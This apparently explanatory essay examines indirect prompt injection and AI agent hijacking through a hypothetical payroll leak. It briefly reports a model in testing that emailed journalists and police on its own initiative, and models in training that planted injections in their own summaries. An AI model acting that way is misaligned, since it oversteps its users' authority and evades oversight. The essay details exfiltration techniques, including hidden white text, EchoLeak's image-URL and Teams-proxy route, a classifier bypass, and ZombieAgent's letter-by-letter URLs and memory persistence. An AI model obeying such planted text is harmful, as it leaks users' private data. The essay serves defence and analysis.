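# Hijacking of AI agents through planted instructions: misuse, model failure or a third category of risk

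## One data leak, three possible causes

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions through tools, such as reading mail, browsing the web or running code. An agent's next step depends partly on what it has just read, so a stranger can sometimes steer it by planting instructions in that content, which the agent follows as if its user had given them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A successful attempt results in third-party hijacking, in which the agent acts for the attacker with its user's access. Private data can leave a company this way even though the user asked for nothing harmful and the agent had no aim of its own to leak it. Such cases are therefore hard to fit into the two familiar categories of a person misusing an AI system and an AI system misbehaving.

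A hypothetical company gives its finance staff an AI agent as an office assistant, with access to the finance manager's mailbox and the department's shared files. The agent emails the payroll file, which contains the names, salaries and bank details of 240 employees, to an address outside the company. The security officer later finds a single log entry showing the time, the email tool, the recipient, the attachment's name and the manager's account. At least three different sequences of events could have produced that entry.

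The manager may have told the assistant to send the salary file to a private address because she is about to leave for a competitor and wants the data.

It is also possible that neither the manager nor an attacker told the assistant to send the data. The manager gave it a legitimate task, which was to clear up a mismatch in last month's pension deductions by the end of the day. The assistant searched the mailbox, found an old thread with an outside consultant who had once fixed a similar problem, and sent the consultant the whole payroll file with a polite request for help.

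Another possibility is that the manager asked the assistant for a list of unpaid invoices and their due dates. One invoice, from a supplier nobody in the office remembers, contained instructions in white text on a white background for any assistant reading it to email the payroll file to a certain address. The assistant sent the file and then produced a correct list of invoices.

A fuller log could help the security officer find the white text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advises developers to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including all of the model's inputs and outputs. Even with such a log, the officer would have to decide what kind of incident to report.

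### What the assistant is made of

The language model inside the assistant only produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox by itself. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, therefore treat an agent as a configured system of four parts, S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model. H is the harness, the software that lists the available tools, holds the passwords and carries out the model's requests. E is the environment, here the mailbox, the shared drive and whatever an email reaches. U is the user or institution that delegates its authority. Zhu and Cai exclude the people affected by the system from U because they may bear the consequences without having delegated anything. In the payroll case, these are the 240 employees.

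The parts work together in a loop. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks this loop into six steps. The agent receives a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and the user's request. It may then fetch background documents and write out some reasoning. The model generates a tool call, a short piece of text that names a tool and its settings. The harness executes the call. The result is added to everything already there, and the loop starts again.

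In the invoice case, the agent opens the invoice in one pass through the loop and sends the email in the next. When the model generates the call to the email tool, it works from one long text, called its context window. This contains the developer's standing instructions, the manager's request, the description of the email tool and the text of the invoice, including the lines in white type. A person looking at the page would have missed those lines, but software that extracts a document's text may pass them to the model with the rest.

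Only some of the parties whose words end up in that window have a right to instruct the agent. Those that do are its principals. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, counts three kinds: itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar arrangement, in which instructions can come from OpenAI, developers and users, and each source's level of authority determines which instruction prevails in a conflict. For the payroll assistant, the principals are the company that trained the model, the employer that deployed it, and the finance manager. Anyone else whose text the agent may read is a third party, including the supplier, the pension consultant, and any stranger who knows the manager's email address.

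Most third parties are harmless, and people use an assistant to handle what they write. The manager wants hers to take the amount and the due date from the invoice and put them in her list. OpenAI's first Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, tried to separate using a text in this way from obeying it. By default, the model was to treat any instructions inside quoted text, attached files and tool results as information, not as orders. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the document, quotes this rule with approval. The rule is clear enough for a human clerk but harder for a model to follow, because of how a model takes in text.

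### Orders and quotations in one stream

Older software had a similar problem, which programmers have largely solved. Many websites used to build database commands by inserting a visitor's text into a prewritten line of SQL, a language for querying databases. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL in place of a name could make the database run it. The solution was the parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

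A language model has no such separation. According to David C, inside a model there is no "data" and there are no "instructions", only the next token. A token is a word or piece of a word, and the model predicts the next one from all the text so far. The white lines in the invoice and the manager's request both reach the model as tokens in one sequence, and both affect what it predicts next.

A mishap from 2024 shows that a model can follow stray instructions even when nobody means any harm. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a running series by the software developer Simon Willison, describes a chatbot that someone built to answer questions from the documentation of one of Willison's programs. Asked about the meaning of life, the chatbot replied in the character of a witty gerbil. The release notes in the documentation included a sample command in which a user tells a model to pretend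 to be a gerbil. The search step had pulled this example into the prompt, and the model followed it as an instruction.

Developers put special markers around each stretch of text to show whether it comes from the system prompt, the user, a tool or the model's own earlier output, and they train models to give these roles different weight. But these markers are only one of several cues to who is speaking, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that other cues often outweigh them.

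To measure this inside the models, they wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role labels. They then trained simple classifiers, which they call role probes, to identify a passage's label from a model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only the label's effect on those activations. The researchers then took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' text as tool output, the label that an opened invoice would carry. If the label determined how the models represented the text, the probes should have stopped classifying it as the user's. But the text still sounded like a user, and across four models the probes gave it a 76 to 88 per cent probability of being user text and never more than a 20 per cent probability of being tool output.

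The same measurement predicted which data-leak attacks would work. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file while it summarised a web page, changing only the framing around the hidden command. The attack succeeded in 2 per cent of attempts when the probes rated the command least like user text, and in 70 per cent when they rated it most like user text. The four models were mid-sized (20 to 120 billion parameters), and the largest commercial models may well distinguish the roles more clearly.

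Newer models refuse many crude injections. In another of the team's experiments, plain planted commands worked at most 2 per cent of the time on every model but one. The rate rose to between 56 and 70 per cent when the planted text also imitated the style of the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues conclude that the refusals come from training on similar attacks, and that the models still do not reliably track where a text came from. That reading fits their measurements and would also explain why a model can do well on a list of known attacks but fail on an unfamiliar one.

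### Where the terms come from, and what jailbreaking is

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that OpenAI's GPT-3, when asked to translate a sentence into French, could be made to print something else if the sentence told it to ignore its directions. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name prompt injection because developers were combining their own instructions with untrusted text, as in SQL injection. He hoped for a fix like the parameterised query, but by April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models. Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, thinks that the company Preamble probably found the flaw before Goodside but did not publicise it at first.

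In Goodside's example, the person typing the trick is also the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that the attacker can be someone else. Models had begun to search the web and read documents, so an attacker without access to the conversation could leave instructions where a model was likely to find them. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page its user had open in the browser. Hidden text on that page was enough to steer the chat. They also described a hypothetical attack on personal assistants that, like the payroll assistant, read emails containing instructions, look up personal data and send emails accordingly.

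The term "indirect prompt injection" is still in use. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, defines agent hijacking as a type of indirect prompt injection and names emails, files and websites as typical carriers of the planted instructions.

People often confuse injection with jailbreaking, in which users work around a model's rules for themselves. Someone who coaxes a chatbot into giving a recipe for napalm by asking for it as a bedtime story has jailbroken it. That user is an adversary attacking the developer's rules. In the invoice history, the manager is the victim, and the planted text need not break any rule about content. Willison gives the example of a message asking an assistant to forward the latest sales figures to an outside address. A filter trained on jailbreaks may stop the napalm story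 but let this message through, because it is worded like ordinary office prose. The message is an attack because of who wrote it. If the manager had typed it, with her accountant's address, it would have been a normal request.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. Some developers put their safety rules in the system prompt, so a user can jailbreak the product by injecting text that overrides it. Attackers can also use jailbreaking tricks to get past a defence against injection. People also define prompt injection differently. Ye and colleagues include a chat jailbreak when the user's text imitates a more privileged role, while Willison reserves the term for attacks on applications that join trusted and untrusted text. Indirect injection avoids most of this confusion because the attacker and the user are different people.

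### Three names for the same log entry

User misuse is harm that the agent's own user deliberately asks for, as the departing manager did. Autonomous misbehaviour is harmful action that no person asked for and no attacker induced, as in the pension history case. In third-party hijacking, an attacker's planted instructions make the agent act for the attacker with its user's access, as happened with the invoice.

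Developers have reported behaviour similar to autonomous misbehaviour, though it may sound the most far-fetched of the three causes. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's published test results for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. Testers put the model in scenarios where its users were doing something seriously wrong, gave it a command line, and told it to take initiative. It frequently took bold steps, including bulk-emailing journalists and law enforcement. The parallel with the pension history is loose, because the testers had invited boldness and the finance manager had not. In 2026 OpenAI published six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour in its models. Willison (2026) singles out one about models in training, some of which had planted injections for themselves in the summaries that agent systems make when the context window fills up.

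Hijacking resembles misuse because a person wanted the harm and put the request into words. But no principal wanted it, and the agent departed from its task, as in misbehaviour. Hijacking also requires an agent that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* treats this combination as the danger sign. Somebody chose to build and deploy the payroll assistant with all three.

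The security officer knows that the file left under the manager's account, through a tool the employer had switched on, because the model's output followed an instruction a stranger had written. Who acted, and should the leak be classed as misuse, an ordinary security attack, a model failure, or a category of its own?

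## How planted text gets private data out of an agent

The payroll assistant combines private data, untrusted content and an outbound channel. In June 2025 Willison called this combination the lethal trifecta. He advised users to avoid it altogether, because nobody knew how to make a model reliably ignore instructions from the wrong person.

### The three elements

Private data means anything the agent can read and the attacker cannot, such as a mailbox, a shared drive or a record of earlier chats. People often connect tools to an agent to give it this access.

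Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker controls and that can reach the model, such as a web page, a comment on a public forum or an email from outside the organization. It is untrusted regardless of who gives it to the model, so a PDF written by a supplier is still untrusted when the finance manager uploads it herself.

The outbound channel is any means by which data could reach the attacker. An email tool can serve as one, and so can a plain web request, because a web address can contain data and the server that receives the request can record the whole address. An agent that requests a picture from an attacker's server can therefore send a password in the picture's address, even if the picture doesn't exist. A link in the agent's answer can send data the same way once the user clicks on it.

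A single tool can supply all three elements. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The connector could read public bug reports, which anyone can file. It could also read the user's private projects and expose their contents by posting proposed code changes.

Removing any one element closes this route to theft. An agent with no private data has nothing worth stealing, and an agent that reads no untrusted content never receives the attacker's instructions. If only the outbound channel is missing, the agent may still obey the planted text and collect the data, but the attacker never gets it. Unlike a filter that tries to recognise attacks, this defence works however the attacker words the text.

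Willison lists more than a dozen products in which such leaks had come to light since April 2023, and almost all the vendors fixed theirs by restricting the outbound channel. Google's Gemini assistant, for example, does not display images from external addresses, so the picture trick fails there (Google, 2025). Finding every channel is difficult, as a case from Microsoft shows.

### EchoLeak, from the email to the attacker's server

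In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, worked out how to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's mail and files. The team called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the team's own account of the attack. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) later described it safeguard by safeguard.

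The attacker sends an employee one email, with no attachment or malware. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injections, but Aim Labs got past it by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the employee, without mentioning an AI system.

The employee does not have to click on anything. Later, she asks Copilot an ordinary work question, perhaps about parental leave. Before answering, Copilot searches her mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history for relevant passages and adds them to its context window. The attacker cannot know what she will ask, so Aim Labs wrote a long email with sections on many routine office topics, which made the search likely to pick one up.

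The context window now contains both the attacker's text and the company's internal material. The planted instructions direct the model to the most sensitive information in that context. Ravia compares this to the confused deputy problem in security engineering, where an unprivileged program uses a privileged one to reach files it could not open itself.

Copilot could not send emails on its own, so Aim Labs had the model put the data into the web address of an image in its answer. Microsoft's software removed external links from answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. The employee's browser then automatically tried to load the image.

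Microsoft had also given the browser a list of approved domains, which should have stopped the attack because the attacker's server was not on it. But the list did include a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any web address passed to it. The browser contacted this service, which then contacted the attacker's server using an address that contained the stolen data. The employee would have seen at most a broken image. The planted text also included a request that the reader never refer to the email, so Copilot did not list the email among its sources.

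Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, before the flaw became public on 11 June, and customers had nothing to install. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips the less common links and embedded images from incoming external content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from drawing on external messages in some contexts. These changes make the attack harder, but they do not help the model tell the employee's request from the attacker's.

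*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no customer whose data an attacker had taken this way.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. That claim is too strong, because Willison's list of leaks in released products starts two years earlier, and nobody is known to have stolen anything with EchoLeak outside Aim Labs' tests. Willison (2025) saw it as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Ravia's narrower claim is easier to defend. According to Ravia, earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or file or could extract only a little data, and EchoLeak had neither restriction.

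### Why the way out is hard to close

EchoLeak's data left through the employee's browser, where her company might have noticed the request. In June 2025, researchers at the security company Radware reported a leak that would be much harder for a company to notice. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on a user who had connected Gmail to Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that works through many sources by itself. The attacker again sent one email, this time with instructions in tiny or white type. While researching the user's inbox, the agent read the email, collected personal data and opened a web address that contained that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so neither the user's computer nor her employer's network would have any record of it.

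OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August. After the fix, ChatGPT could open a web address only exactly as it had received it. This seemed a sensible way to block the attack, since ShadowLeak depended on the agent adding data to an address.

By 26 September Radware's Zvika Babo had reported a way round the new rule. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes the attack, in which the attacker supplies a finished address for each letter, each digit and the space. The agent opens these addresses without altering them, in the order that spells out the stolen data, and the attacker's server records the order.

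The agent now conveys the data through its choice of address. With 37 addresses to choose from, each request can carry log₂ 37, or about 5.2 bits, enough for one character. A ten-letter surname takes ten requests. OpenAI fixed this too, on 16 December, 81 days after Babo's first report. But neither fix solves the general problem, which is that any action can carry private data out if an attacker can observe it and the agent can vary it according to that data.

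Anthropic's web tool for Claude later had much the same problem. A rule that Willison (2026) had admired limited the tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but in July 2026 Ayush Paul found that it also followed links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a website that led Claude through such links letter by letter, and obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following those links.

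Lists of approved destinations have failed in a different way, because an approved destination can pass data on to someone else. EchoLeak passed data out through Teams. Salesforce's list still included a domain whose registration had lapsed, so researchers registered it and received customer data there. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could connect to Anthropic's file-storage service. Researchers got the agent to upload a user's files there with an attacker's account key, so the attacker could download them.

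OpenAI's strictest defence so far is Lockdown Mode, which it began offering to ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026. It limits the outbound requests that could send private data out. Injections can still appear in what ChatGPT reads and distort its answers. Willison approves of the restriction because it does not depend on a model recognising an attack. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends the mode for people at elevated risk and concedes that it limits some functionality. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

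### Meta's Rule of Two

An attacker who controls an agent may want something other than data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to cover more of these cases. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
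- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as deleting a file, placing an order or editing a database. If a task needs all three properties, Meta wants the agent's actions approved by a person or checked in another reliable way.

Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant much like the finance manager's. The developer could remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment without real data. To restrict C, the developer could let it send mail only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft first. Any of these would have kept the payroll file from the stranger, though the human check would work only if the person paid attention. Meta warns that users may confirm a warning without reading it.

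Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because the trifecta covers only theft. But he objected to Meta's diagram labelling each pair of properties "safe", because an agent with A and C, which reads strangers' text and can change things, can do harm even without access to private data.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, including those that hold no private data. On this reading, an agent without B can change only things that matter little to its user, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

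The reply repairs the rule by relying more on B, so a developer now has to recognise every system in which a change could hurt the user. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) reports a case where a developer could easily get this wrong. Researchers planted a product review that copied the internal identifier of a real button on a shopping page. A browser agent trying to click "Read More" clicked "Buy Now" instead and placed an order. The attack did not require any data to leave or the review to contain an instruction. On Ayzenberg's reading, a shop account with a saved payment card is a sensitive system, so this agent has all three properties. A developer who thinks of B as "private data" might count only two and let the agent run unsupervised. Willison's objection to the original diagram is therefore fair, and it is still a useful warning about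 how people will apply the corrected one.

Meta treats a fresh context window as a new start, but an agent with memory can carry untrusted content from one session into the next. ChatGPT can store notes about a user and read them in later conversations, and Babo used this memory to make the ZombieAgent attack last. The user shared one malicious file, which caused ChatGPT to save the attacker's rules as memories. In every later chat, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's step before answering. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using memory after connected accounts in the same chat, but it could still use memory first and connected accounts second.

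### A small success rate, many times over

Willison often remarks that in application security 99 per cent is a failing grade. The reason is that attackers can try again. If each planted message succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success in n messages is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.01 and n = 300, the chance that every message fails is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, so the attacker has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. With 69 messages, the chance is already 50 per cent.

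| Success rate per message | 30 messages | 300 messages | 3,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

A defence that cuts the success rate to a tenth makes the attacker send about ten times as many messages for the same chance of success. This helps against someone who must write each message by hand, but much less against someone with a mailing program. The attacker can also spread the messages across many people. One email to each of 300 employees gives the same 95 per cent chance that at least one assistant leaks something.

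The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the attempts are independent. Repeating a message gives the attacker some new chances, because a model can respond differently to the same text, but those attempts are not fully independent. Suppose that one wording in a hundred always works and the others never do. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 300 times has a 1 per cent chance of success. Sending 300 different wordings brings the chance back to about 95 per cent, and an attacker who can test wordings on a copy of the product beforehand may need only one message.

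Even very good test results leave room for such attacks to succeed. Willison reports an evaluation from the summer of 2026 in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. If those attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have about a 70 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate may well be far lower, but 720 attempts are too few to establish that.

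### The element that only hijacking needs

The departing manager and the assistant that wrote to the pension consultant both got the salary file out without planted text. Private data and an outbound channel are therefore enough for a user to misuse an agent or for an agent to release data on its own. Of the trifecta's three elements, only untrusted content is specific to hijacking.

Untrusted content in the log does not prove a hijacking, however, because almost every office assistant reads something that outsiders wrote. The old thread with the pension consultant was also third-party text, and it influenced where the file went, but it did not tell anyone to send the file. The security officer would need to find an instruction in the untrusted content and some reason to think the agent acted on it.

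An employer who lets the assistant read only vetted text prevents hijacking to the extent that the vetting works, but does little about misuse or model failure. Restricting the data it can read or where it can send data helps against all three. One of Meta's examples of an agent that satisfies the Rule of Two is a coding agent that can read and change a company's live systems and is protected by filtering what it reads. A malicious employee could still use it to do damage, and it could still make a destructive change that nobody asked for. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the dangers that the rule does not address.

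The trifecta is a model of data theft, so an agent that lacks one of its elements may still be open to sabotage. For example, Babo showed that planted text could lead ChatGPT to give harmful advice by altering the medical history in its memory, an attack that needs no outbound channel.

The trifecta also leaves open who is responsible. The payroll leak required the stranger's instruction, the model's compliance and the employer's choice of tools, so all three caused it, but that gives no reason to blame one party over another.

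### What has turned up in the wild

EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent are all demonstrations by researchers. By 2026 there was also good evidence that other people were planting instructions for AI systems. There is much less evidence that anyone has lost data or money as a result.

The largest count comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one affected page per 100,000 addresses. A few recurring templates accounted for most of the injections. About 70 per cent were in parts of a page's code that a browser does not display. Many had aims other than theft, such as improving a product's reputation, detecting bots or protecting content from them. In 5,200 experiments on 13 models, compliance with the planted text reached at most 8 per cent,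 for smaller models that received the page as plain text. This is low for a single page, but the chance that at least one injection succeeds rises with repeated attempts.

Google searched for typical injection phrases in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. Gemini classified the results, and people then checked them. Most early hits were articles about prompt injection. The real attempts included pranks, advice on how to summarise a page, and efforts to promote a business. Only a few aimed to steal data, and these were crude. But Google found 32 per cent more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025.

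Some planted instructions would be harmful if an agent obeyed them. The security company Forcepoint published ten examples from live websites in April 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes several. One is meant to extract a secret API key, which programs use like a password. Another is meant to make a coding agent delete files, and a third contains full instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint took the reuse of templates across sites as a sign of organised tooling. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported its first case of planted text meant to get an advertisement past an AI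 reviewer.

The case that comes closest to a loss was investigated by the security company Zscaler in July 2026. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, a live website offered a fake Python library and contained hidden instructions for AI agents to pay a "licence fee" of 0.0012 ether, a few dollars in cryptocurrency. Zscaler tested the site on an agent in an isolated environment, using 26 different models, and four of them paid. The attacker's real wallet had received some payments, but none matched the amount the site requested, so they may have come from something else.

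These studies mostly cover the public web, so they would miss emails like those in EchoLeak and ShadowLeak. Google's archive also leaves out most social media. A company whose data was sent out from a vendor's servers might find nothing in its own logs to report. A shortage of confirmed thefts is therefore only weak evidence that thefts are rare.

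## The view that the attacker is the actor

Of the three causes of the payroll leak, only the planted instruction came from someone who wanted the file to leave the company. The stranger who planted it chose the file, wrote the request and supplied the address. The manager wanted a list of invoices, and nothing suggests that the assistant had its own use for the bank details of 240 people.

The case for leaving hijacking in an existing category starts from this difference. Suppose the stranger had stolen the manager's password, opened the assistant and typed the same request into the chat box. Few people would doubt that the stranger had acted. With the invoice, he put the same sentence into the same context window for the same purpose, but by another route. If he is the actor when he types the request, it is hard to see why he stops being the actor when he hides it in an invoice. The law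 can also hold people responsible for what they do through someone who knows nothing of the plan.

This view has two versions. In one, hijacking is misuse of AI by someone other than the user, and in the other, it is an ordinary attack on a computer system.

### Misuse by someone other than the user

Writers on AI risk often sort harms by who wants them. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) weigh two dangers of future general AI: a system whose goals differ from those its designers intended, and a system that faithfully serves people with bad goals. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind give a fuller scheme in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, with four areas of risk and a key driver for each.

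| Risk area | What happens | Key driver |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user intentionally instructs the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary |
| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary |
| Mistakes | The AI system causes harm without knowing that its outputs will do so | The real world is complex |
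| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, with no single one at fault | Incentives, culture and similar forces |

The paper is about harms large enough to affect humanity, and the harm from a leaked payroll file is far smaller. But Shah and colleagues write that the four areas apply to AI harms in general, so it is fair to apply them to the payroll case.

The departing manager's case is clearly misuse. The email to the pension consultant is a mistake or a case of misalignment, depending on what the assistant "knew", a word the paper uses very broadly. The invoice case is harder to classify. It does not meet the definition of misuse, because the only user in the story asked for a list of invoices.

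This case fits only part of Shah and colleagues' account of a mistake. The manager neither asked for the harm nor intended it, which is how they separate mistakes from misuse. But they also describe mistakes as an area without an adversary, in which standard safety engineering such as testing can greatly reduce the risk. A stranger who can keep rewriting his invoice until it works is an adversary, so passing a test on last month's invoices is little evidence that the agent will resist the next one he sends.

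With a small change, the definition of misuse would cover the stranger, and Shah and colleagues come close to making that change. In one passage they write that misuse occurs when "a human" deliberately uses the system to cause harm, which would cover the stranger if planting text counts as using the system. They also call their definition similar to the one Brundage and colleagues gave in 2018 for "malicious use", which includes anyone who compromises an AI system in order to undermine another person's security, as the stranger did. They also consider human purpose when classifying loss of control, and would treat as misuse the cases that the International AI Safety Report calls "intentional".

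The switch from "user" to "human" may just be loose wording, so the places where the paper mentions prompt injection are a better guide. In the chapter on misuse, Shah and colleagues describe it as a jailbreaking method, a way to get round the developer's safety instructions. In a passage on computer security in the chapter on misalignment, they note that outside attackers can compromise a system that is not misaligned, for example by prompt injection. They recommend the protections that companies already use against untrusted software and disloyal insiders, such as isolating the system, limiting its access and logging what it does.

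The paper considers third parties, but it puts the defence against them with the defences against a hostile model. That counts against the misuse version, because Shah and colleagues group risks by remedy. Many of their remedies for misuse target the user. Developers can vet customers, watch their accounts for suspicious requests and ban those who break the rules, but the finance manager would pass any such check. Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, but the stranger's request looks like ordinary office work.

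A defender of the misuse view can cite Shah and colleagues, who say the four areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive and suggest combining the remedies from each area in mixed cases. One could call hijacking misuse, because of the stranger's purpose, and still use the safeguards for misalignment. This would work, but the label "misuse" would then identify who was to blame while giving very little guidance on what to do.

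The word "misuse" has another difficulty. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that people can misuse a powerful AI system for their own plans only if it is aligned well enough to carry out its operators' goals. The hijacked assistant carried out a stranger's goals against its operators' wishes. The stranger was taking over someone else's tool more than misusing one he had been free to use, and that is closer to what security engineers mean by an attack.

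### The compiler and the billing file

The security version does not need to broaden a definition, because computer security has never assumed that the attacker is the user. The field also has an old model for this case, the confused deputy problem, to which Ravia compared EchoLeak. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells what Norm Hardy calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

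Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can execute. They could also name a file in which the compiler should write debugging notes. The compiler stored statistics on which language features people used in a system directory called SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there.

The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer found out the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for the compiler's debugging notes. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there. It did, so the compiler's notes overwrote Tymshare's billing information.

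Hardy asks who was to blame and then considers some repairs. The compiler could refuse to put debugging notes anywhere in SYSX, but someone with proper access might have a good reason to want them there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one was added. In his view, the code that wrote the notes was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when the staff gave the compiler its extra permission.

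He argues that the failure occurred because the compiler had authority from two sources and could not keep them separate. Each customer lent it authority to write to that customer's files, and Tymshare gave it authority to write in SYSX. It should have used only the customer's authority when writing debugging notes, but it could not specify to the operating system which authority to use. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two.

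Hardy favours a solution called a capability, which identifies a file and gives its holder the right to use it. A customer who wants debugging notes gives the compiler a capability for the file where they should go. A customer with no right to change the billing file has no capability for it, and can't have the notes written there just by knowing the file's name.

The payroll case has the same structure, though the parties have changed places:

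| | Tymshare | The payroll case |
|---|---|---|
| The deputy | The compiler | The assistant |
| Whose authority it used | Tymshare's | The finance manager's |
| Who chose the target | The customer running the compiler | The stranger who wrote the invoice |
| What the permission check found | The compiler may write in SYSX | The manager's account may read the file and send email |

At Tymshare, the person running the program exploited it, whereas the manager running the AI agent in the finance office was the victim. That difference kept the invoice out of DeepMind's definition of misuse, but it doesn't affect Hardy's analysis, which depends on whose authority an action uses and who chooses its target. The manager supplied the authority to open the payroll file and send an email, and the stranger chose the file and the recipient.

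This test needs care because outsiders often choose targets in honest office work. If the manager tells the assistant to pay an invoice, the supplier provides the account number, and she wants the assistant to use it. The deputy is confused only if the user's authority did not cover the action. A request for a list of invoices did not cover emailing the payroll file, but it would be much harder to say what "sort out whatever the suppliers need" covers.

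The confused deputy also supports the view that the attacker is the actor less than it may seem to. Hardy never says whether the customer meant harm, and his analysis does not depend on it, since a merely curious customer would also have destroyed the bills. He traces the fault to the permission that Tymshare's staff had granted. By his test, the chatbot that answered as a gerbil was a confused deputy too, although nobody had attacked it.

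The two versions of the view therefore have different requirements. Misuse requires a bad purpose, while a confused deputy requires only that someone without authority directed the authority of someone else. The security version supports the conclusion that the stranger acted only if his purpose is added from the misuse version. Hardy's story also shows that a program can do serious damage on an outsider's instructions without having any aim of its own, as the compiler did when it destroyed the bills.

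### Attacker and victim in the security literature

In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues that classifies attacks on AI systems partly by what the attacker wants and what they can control. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's primary user. A third party carries out an indirect prompt injection, which often harms the primary user. The third party needs "resource control", the ability to change something the model will read, such as a document or a web page.

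Vassilev and colleagues list at least three goals for such an attacker: making the system unavailable, making it work against its purpose, and gaining access to private information.

They use "misuse" for a different goal, getting around restrictions that a system's owner has placed on it, such as those against harmful output. The stranger with the invoice did not need to get around any such restriction. Someone who calls hijacking "misuse" and someone who calls it "an attack" may therefore agree completely about the stranger but file the same report under different headings.

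The attacker view is strongest in one of the taxonomy's examples. A malicious email could instruct an assistant to send similar emails to everyone in its user's contact list, and each assistant that obeyed would pass the message on. By the third round, the log would show an email from one innocent colleague to another, even though only the person who wrote the original email wanted any of this to happen.

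The taxonomy shows that security specialists can describe hijacking without a new category. It is weaker evidence that this description is right, because Vassilev and colleagues set out to cover attacks, not failures that involve no adversary. The email to the pension consultant falls outside their scope, although the same tool sent the same file.

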